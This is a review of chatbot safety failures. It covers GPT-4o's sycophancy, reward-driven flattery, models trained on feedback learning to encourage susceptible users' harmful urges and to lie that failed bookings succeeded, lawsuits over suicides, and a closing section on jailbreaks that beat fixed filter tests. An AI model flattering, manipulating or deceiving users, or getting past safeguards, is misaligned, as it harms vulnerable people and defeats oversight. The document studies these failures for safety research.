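The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

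OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces sycophancy in a model update to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies like those that reward signals scored highly. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

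OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. That test tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well on it, whether or not its advice was good.

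The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The ratings also can't explain why GPT-4o endorsed delusions so often in the tests by Moore and colleagues, because those tests used a version from November 2024 and OpenAI added the ratings in April 2025.

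Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases agreement with false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% with β = 1, so a small bias in the reward increases agreement most where the model already gave both responses fairly often.

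Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models, which predict the replies people will prefer, favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write many replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on people's preferences can therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions even while making it more truthful on most.

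The harm can also fall on a small minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge, such as going back to drugs, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their urges, while it treated everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

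A test on average users would barely detect this. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model fails all of them but nobody else, its safe-response rate is still 98%. A test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in a booking task. The chatbot trained without the filter had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, and filtering led it to learn to talk users out of booking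 instead.

These users were all simulated, and real people may not reward harmful encouragement so consistently. But Meta's developers found a milder version of the problem in real ratings. *CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 report on 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explains that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. A model that learns to predict these ratings therefore learns to favour flattery. The report concludes that such predictors are unsuitable as a direct reward, and the developers used their predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

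Meta's A/B test of version 12 of its model revealed that the training had exploited errors in the reward model for user traffic. That reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, while a second reward model, based on internal traffic, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. OpenAI's A/B test could not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy in this way, because users liked the sycophantic replies.

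### Training for warmth

A developer might want a chatbot that is kind but still corrects people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it more flattering. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, which means they trained finished models a little further on a small dataset. Four were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the fifth was GPT-4o.

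The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap widened when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness or stated a wrong belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
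| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer checking only refusals would have missed the rise in errors. But a person who feels low and wrongly believes that a prescribed medicine is useless may get sympathy and agreement from a warm model when they need a correction.

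To check that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but by less and not consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison lacks a neutral version, trained on the same conversations with the original replies. They added one, using 15,870 conversations and three open models with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average results on the three knowledge tests that both teams used.

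| Model | Original | Trained on unaltered chats | Trained on warm chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 54% | 58% |

On average, training on the unaltered chats lowered scores by 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. In these models, then, further training caused the loss, and warmth added nothing measurable to it overall. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which is long casual chats, and the tests, which are single factual questions.

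The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models and trained them lightly. They found a clear loss of general knowledge only in their smallest model, Llama-8B, which dropped 8.6 points on a standard test. Heavy training on ill-matched data may damage a small model so much that any effect of warmth can't be detected. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of two of the three tests in the table, which leave a model little room to soften an answer. Warmth therefore remains a plausible cause of errors in larger models, and the most useful next experiment would be to test a neutral version of one of those models.

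Shi and colleagues also found that emotional wording doesn't always make answers worse. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions and problems, and gave them to original and fine-tuned versions of two models. Honesty under pressure improved in all six versions, while medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama model's score on medical problems dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered an upset user's medical question with a referral to crisis support. Happy messages had the lowest rate of safe responses, or tied for it, in every version.

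None of these experiments measured how a warm model handles a suicidal user, and the evidence from commercial products is only suggestive. OpenAI's more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant regressed on mental health and emotional reliance, as we would expect if warmth makes models less safe, but other things changed besides its tone.

### Training on harmless data

Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless material, such as customer-service chats, can make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes this as an established finding and adds that the choice of harmless examples matters.

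Researchers disagree about why further training weakens safety. One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so little prevents a harmful reply once further training changes how replies begin. Others argue that safety depends on a small part of the network, which later training can easily overwrite, or that models tend to revert to what they learned from the enormous amount of text in their original training. Still others find that the effect depends on how similar the new examples are to those used in safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which surveys these explanations, also points out that filtering harmful examples out of a dataset leaves in harmless ones that happen to weaken safety.

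The effect of harmless training data on safety varies by model. Shi and colleagues trained their neutral models on unaltered chats and tested each with 700 safety prompts. Qwen3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 7% to 13% after training, far too large a change to be chance. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 10% to 11%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 19% to 16%, which may be noise. A developer therefore can't assume that data which was safe for one model will be safe for the next.

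A simple precaution is to keep examples of refusals in the new training data. Ibrahim and colleagues gave refusals the same weight as factual questions, creative writing and other common uses. This may be why their warm models still refused harmful requests, though they did not train a version without the refusals for comparison.

Choosing data that resembles the model's intended tasks also seems to help. When Shi and colleagues replaced the casual chats with 4,803 examples drawn from ten relevant datasets, most of the losses in mathematics and general knowledge disappeared. The new dataset was less than a third the size of the old one, which could account for some of the improvement. But the new data did not reliably protect safety. Llama's safe-response rate rose by 6 to 8 points, while Qwen's fell by 4 to 8.

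Repairing a model after harmful training may be harder than protecting it in advance. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that had learned harmful behaviour and then received harmless training. Before the harmless training, a grader rated the model's answer to an image question at 95 for misalignment. Afterwards, the grader rated its new answer at 55 because it still contained judgmental stereotypes. This single answer illustrates partial recovery but does not show how common it is.

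Companies often train commercial models further. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training that combined many separately tested adjustments. It is unknown whether harmless data caused any of the regressions reported in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI could test this by retraining the affected model without the new data and running the same safety tests on both versions.

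### What the model knows about the user

Chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations. This ought to make them safer for vulnerable people, since a reply that suits most users can be dangerous for a few. For example, borrowing money to invest might be reasonable advice for someone with savings and a steady job, but ruinous for someone with a gambling problem.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested three models on health and financial questions from users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Graders scored the advice from 1 to 7, with or without knowing the user's situation. Advice to highly vulnerable users scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the grader knew the situation and the model did not. The score rose to almost 4 when users included relevant details in their questions. That was still lower than the score for health advice to low-vulnerability users, which was about 5 either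 way.

Even when the question included those details, a grader who did not know the person's situation rated the advice to highly vulnerable users about a point higher than a grader who did. A safety test that scores replies from the conversation alone can therefore overrate advice to the vulnerable users it is meant to protect.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless long-term memories about users substantially reduced safety across the models and memory systems it tested. It calls the mechanism intent legitimation, in which remembered information about the user makes a harmful request look justified. For example, a model with a memory that the user is a conscientious pharmacist may treat a question about dangerous doses as professional, even if the user is asking in despair. The researchers sent each harmful request on its own instead of within a longer conversation,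 so the results separate the effect of memory from that of a gradual build-up.

These findings are compatible, because a detail can give the model a reason for caution by revealing a risk or remove one by suggesting an innocent purpose. The same fact can do both, so the cleanest experiments change only one fact at a time. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) does this for mental health. It gives a model identical tasks with matched user descriptions that differ only in whether the user discloses a mental health condition, and measures how much of a harmful task the model completes and how often it refuses.

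A model's training also affects how it uses personal details. The model trained by Williams and colleagues used them to identify users it could exploit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a general increase. OpenAI's safety context feature also draws on earlier conversations, but uses them to make replies safer.

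### Repairs and their costs

Some repairs improve safety in one area but worsen it in another, so a developer has to choose which regression to accept. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support, for instance because their complaint was justified. With their normal instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put facts first reduced sycophancy in every model, but across all 500 conversations, seven of the eight more often withheld support that the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with the instruction reworded to allow warmth, two of four models still became colder.

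Training gives finer control than an instruction, but it too can make a model worse in other ways. Shi and colleagues tried to teach models when to be warm by training them on warm examples for emotional support, firm ones for users who were wrong, and direct ones for mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B became safer and slightly better at counselling, but the share of its replies that resisted sycophancy rose from 3.7% to only 9.6%. Its score on a programming test fell from 43% to 32%, and it became less honest under pressure.

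Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The result depends on reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. They have not tested whether the correction preserves the other benefits of training.

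Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that repairs need not cause losses elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each of the ten failures, the agents found a method that passed this check and worked on a test they had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

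Many methods failed the check, including some proposed by experienced human researchers. Fixing the failure therefore often causes losses elsewhere, but whether it does depends on the method. The repairs were also incomplete. In some of the sycophancy runs, the best methods closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The check tested only for clear losses in three areas, so smaller losses or losses in other abilities could have gone undetected.

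Chen and colleagues then ran a stricter test on a commercial model. They took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training, and had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data to fix all ten failures at once. This time they rejected any dataset that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after its full training.

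This shows that a developer can improve several kinds of safety in a large model at once if it checks each one and discards the changes that do damage. The ten failures did not include responses to suicidal users, emotional reliance or the protection of minors, so a method that passed every check could still have made those worse. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any commercial model is likely to receive.

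## Evidence from real use

Tests with simulated patients and scripted teenagers can show how a chatbot fails, but not what happens to the people who use it every day. Evidence about those people comes from developers' usage data, court filings, news investigations and chat logs that users have given to researchers. Most of it reaches the public through someone with a stake in the matter, such as the developer, a plaintiff's lawyer or a person who was harmed.

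### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
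|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding their numbers together would count some people more than once. With a billion weekly users, the same percentages would mean 700,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning.

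OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. Because the signs are so rare, even a small rate of false positives could distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody were in danger, which is two-thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning. A detector could also miss people, since someone may ask ChatGPT only for a recipe during a manic episode.

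A weekly share is also a poor guide to the yearly share. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, the share who show signs of suicidal planning at some point in a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8%, if different people do each week.

The estimates count users at risk, most of whom may have received good replies. OpenAI reported how much its October 2025 update had reduced bad replies in live traffic, but not how common they were before or after. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1.2 million people at risk received bad replies from ChatGPT.

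### Three measures of the same improvement

OpenAI evaluated the update in live traffic, with an automated test, and by having psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies. The table shows the reduction in undesired replies by each method. The reductions on the automated test are calculated from the scores OpenAI reported before and after the update.

| Type of conversation | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians |
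|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every row, although they compared the new GPT-5 with the weakest baseline, GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had said gave more than 25% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's bad replies, a total reduction of roughly 74%, which is almost twice what the clinicians found.

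Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the clinicians, who reached the same verdict on a reply only 71–77% of the time. For example, if each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. If undesired replies actually fell from 40% to 10%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of 49% instead of 75%.

The clinicians also rated deliberately difficult conversations, on which a model may improve less than in ordinary ones. Another possibility is that OpenAI's automated graders overrate the new model. The company used the same written descriptions of good and bad behaviour to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to satisfy the descriptions better than it learned to help. The clinicians' figures are therefore the safest of the three to rely on, and they still show a substantial improvement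 over GPT-4o.

### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its short tests had not captured this weakness. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

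"Degrade" describes the mechanism loosely. A conversation changes the text the model reads before each reply, but not the model's parameters, so the safety training stays intact. After several hundred messages, the latest cry for help is a tiny part of that text, and much of the rest may be the model's own friendly and accommodating replies, a pattern it tends to continue.

OpenAI first responded by switching sensitive conversations to safer models partway through. By October 2025, ChatGPT was doing this and also nudging people to take breaks during long sessions. This routing helps when a message is recognisably sensitive, but it can miss a conversation that becomes dangerous gradually. OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, but did not explain whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of whole conversations.

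The weakness persisted. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still discouraged self-harm less often when Moore and colleagues gave it several hundred earlier messages.

Two months after that release, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a more direct remedy. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the conversation. To cover signs spread over several conversations, a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT consults only when a serious risk arises. If someone writes on Monday about wanting to die and on Thursday asks a seemingly harmless question about medication, ChatGPT should answer that question more carefully.

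In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When warning signs were spread across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave a model that still fails most of the time.

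The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a false summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous or miss a real risk. OpenAI limited the work to self-harm and harm to others, so it does not cover a user who slowly comes to believe that the chatbot is conscious but mentions neither.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published its August 2025 statement on the day that Adam Raine's parents sued the company for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide in April. The family alleges that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

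According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is right, the system detected the messages but no safeguard acted on them. Human reviewers cannot easily fill that gap. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

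OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. But vulnerable users can behave like attackers, and if a distressed 16-year-old can talk his way past a safeguard, it has still failed to protect him.

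Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot that mentions a hotline 100 times and later gives dangerous help fits the failure OpenAI described in its August statement. The 100 referrals are hard to interpret because the public doesn't know how many of Adam's messages called for one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check either side's selection.

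No court has ruled on who is right. Raine is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawsuits from several California counties that one San Francisco judge is handling together. There were about two dozen cases in July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In November, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

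### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An older case concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The company answered that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

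In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. She pointed to the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools.

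A missing age check is a design failure, which a court can examine without deciding whether any particular reply was harmful. It is much harder to prove that a character's words pushed a child towards suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached that question, and Garcia dropped the case on October 15. The court file does not include the settlement terms. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, after struggling for revenue and facing lawsuits, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

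A settlement is not an admission of fault or a verdict. As of October 25, 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of failures. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Their examples include chatbots that encouraged delusions or failed to discourage suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings.

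### Meta's rules and Grok's images

Two child-safety failures are better documented than most lawsuits, because one left a written policy and the other happened in public.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples allowing such conversations were errors, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 the company said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

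Meta's written rules had no safeguard against romantic replies to children, so a child could receive one without tricking the chatbot. A grader applying those rules would have passed a romantic reply to a 13-year-old, and a safe-response rate based on such grades could not have revealed the failure.

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit posted photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to undress the people in the photographs, and it published the results. Some of the images showed children. xAI's rules already forbade sexualised images of children, but users got them with plain requests because the safeguard that should have enforced the rules was too weak for the new feature. In January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users and then announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

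Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could estimate how often it failed, which they cannot do for private chats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had produced in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so its margin of sampling error is roughly 20%, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Even so, the estimate clearly shows that the failure was widespread.

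### Chat logs from people who report harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 4,761 private conversations, donated by 19 people or their families. Many participants came from a support group for people who had suffered emotional harm from chatbots. One had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. *DelusionEval* later took its test cases from the same logs, so the two studies are not independent.

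The researchers defined 28 types of message, from flattery to threats of violence, and had a language model look for them. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to the most serious messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. It responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and 33%. Either is alarming, though a few people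 could have sent most of the messages.

These checks also show how unreliable automated counts of rare events can be. The researchers read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. The model's count alone would have overstated the number of violent messages by 62%, ignoring any it missed. OpenAI's traffic estimates have the same problem at a much larger scale.

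Romantic messages and chatbot claims of sentience may help explain why some conversations in the logs became so long. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same.

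Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may promote long conversations or result from them. People who are already attached to a chatbot probably talk to it longer and flirt with it more. If the messages prolong conversations, they lead to the long exchanges in which safeguards are least reliable.

Real logs can also contain failures that a laboratory test misses. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same messages again for *DelusionEval*, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. The choice of passages probably explains part of the drop, but the researchers note that the replay also left out parts of ChatGPT, such as its system prompt and its memory of other conversations. If those parts made the original replies worse, tests through the API understate the failures that users experienced.

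As with *DelusionEval*, these percentages don't apply to ordinary users, and the researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs can't show whether a chatbot harms one user in a thousand or one in a million.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A chat log can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, when in the conversation it did so, and sometimes which safeguard failed, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case depends on this question, because Adam's history of suicidal thoughts makes it possible that he would have died anyway. But that history doesn't settle the question in OpenAI's favour, because a dangerous reply is most likely to harm someone already at risk.

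Some people will die by suicide after talking to a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on suicide risk. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year. A 1% change in their risk would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and two dozen lawsuits are compatible with a change in either direction.

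Publicly reported cases do not show how common these harms are either. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots during a mental health crisis, notes that only a few cases involving teenagers have been documented and that their frequency and causal mechanisms remain unclear. Medical records may eventually give a better count, because they also cover people who never contact a lawyer or a journalist. One review of psychiatrists' case notes, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But when a psychiatrist records that a patient talked to a chatbot about a delusion, the conversation may be a symptom of the illness and not its cause.

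A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure cause. Moore and colleagues also cite one in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved significantly more with a generative AI chatbot than people on a waiting list did. This is better evidence of benefit than any lawsuit is of harm. However, the trial tested a chatbot offered as treatment, and detecting a rare catastrophe would require far more participants. Researchers also could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to be dangerous.

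Developers could reduce the uncertainty by releasing more of their data. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases with no reported injury. Comparing those cases with similar conversations that ended well could show which replies tend to come before a crisis. Even then, the outcome would often be unknown, because a company can see that someone has stopped writing but not why.

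## Why passing a fixed test does not show that a filter is robust

A filter can pass a fixed test and still fail against an attacker. Unlike most of the people in those chat logs and lawsuits, an attacker sets out to defeat the safeguard and looks for whatever it handles worst. A fixed test can miss these weaknesses because it measures average performance, usually allows one attempt per prompt, and often covers one layer at a time.

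### From the average to the worst case

Suppose a filter blocks 999 of 1,000 harmful test prompts. If the developer drew these prompts at random from a larger collection, the filter probably misses less than about 0.5% of that collection. Now suppose it misses every request in one unusual style, which accounts for one in 10,000 prompts in the collection. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. An attacker who discovers the style can use it for every request, and the filter will miss them all.

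In symbols, the test estimates

average failure rate = Σ D(x) × f(x)

where D(x) is the share of prompts that are of kind x, and f(x) is the chance that the filter misses that kind. An attacker chooses D, and will put all the weight on the kind with the highest f(x). A test of a million prompts from the same collection would probably catch the unusual style, but it would still miss any style that the collection lacks.

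*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much a filter's score can depend on the choice of test prompts. One filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, blocked all 100 prompts from a class of attack that produces odd-looking text and none of 100 from a class that produces fluent text. A probe that reads the model's activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks, which the researchers had optimised against the probe. A much larger filter, a language model trained to classify harmful content, blocked 96–98% of each of the three kinds of prompt. Some filters therefore do generalise, but a test on plain requests alone would have made the probe look nearly as good as the larger filter.

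Researchers who test only against fixed attacks can find that building a robust defence "often appears deceptively easy", according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Stronger attacks give better evidence, but withstanding them does not prove that a defence is robust. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model may fail on inputs that current attacks cannot find.

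A static test can also miss failures because it is small. Developers test on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a deployed model may process billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when the model nearly always refused, and extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would grow with more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the method assumes that test and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt.

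### Repeated attempts

The formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, does not exactly match real attempts. Differences between requests make attackers slower to succeed than the formula predicts, but attackers can also succeed faster by learning from earlier attempts.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of attempts for half of all forbidden requests and never fails for the other half. The average failure rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula predicts that an attacker will succeed on 95% of requests after 300 attempts each. But the attacker would get answers to nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of all requests.

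Real models show a milder version of this pattern. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the researchers automatically sent many random variations of 159 harmful requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one variation worked for 41% of the requests after 100 attempts and for 78% after 10,000. If all the requests had been equally difficult, the first figure would imply a success rate above 99% after only 900 attempts. For many models, the success rate S after N attempts instead roughly followed a power law,

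−log S = a × N^(−b)

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the type of input.

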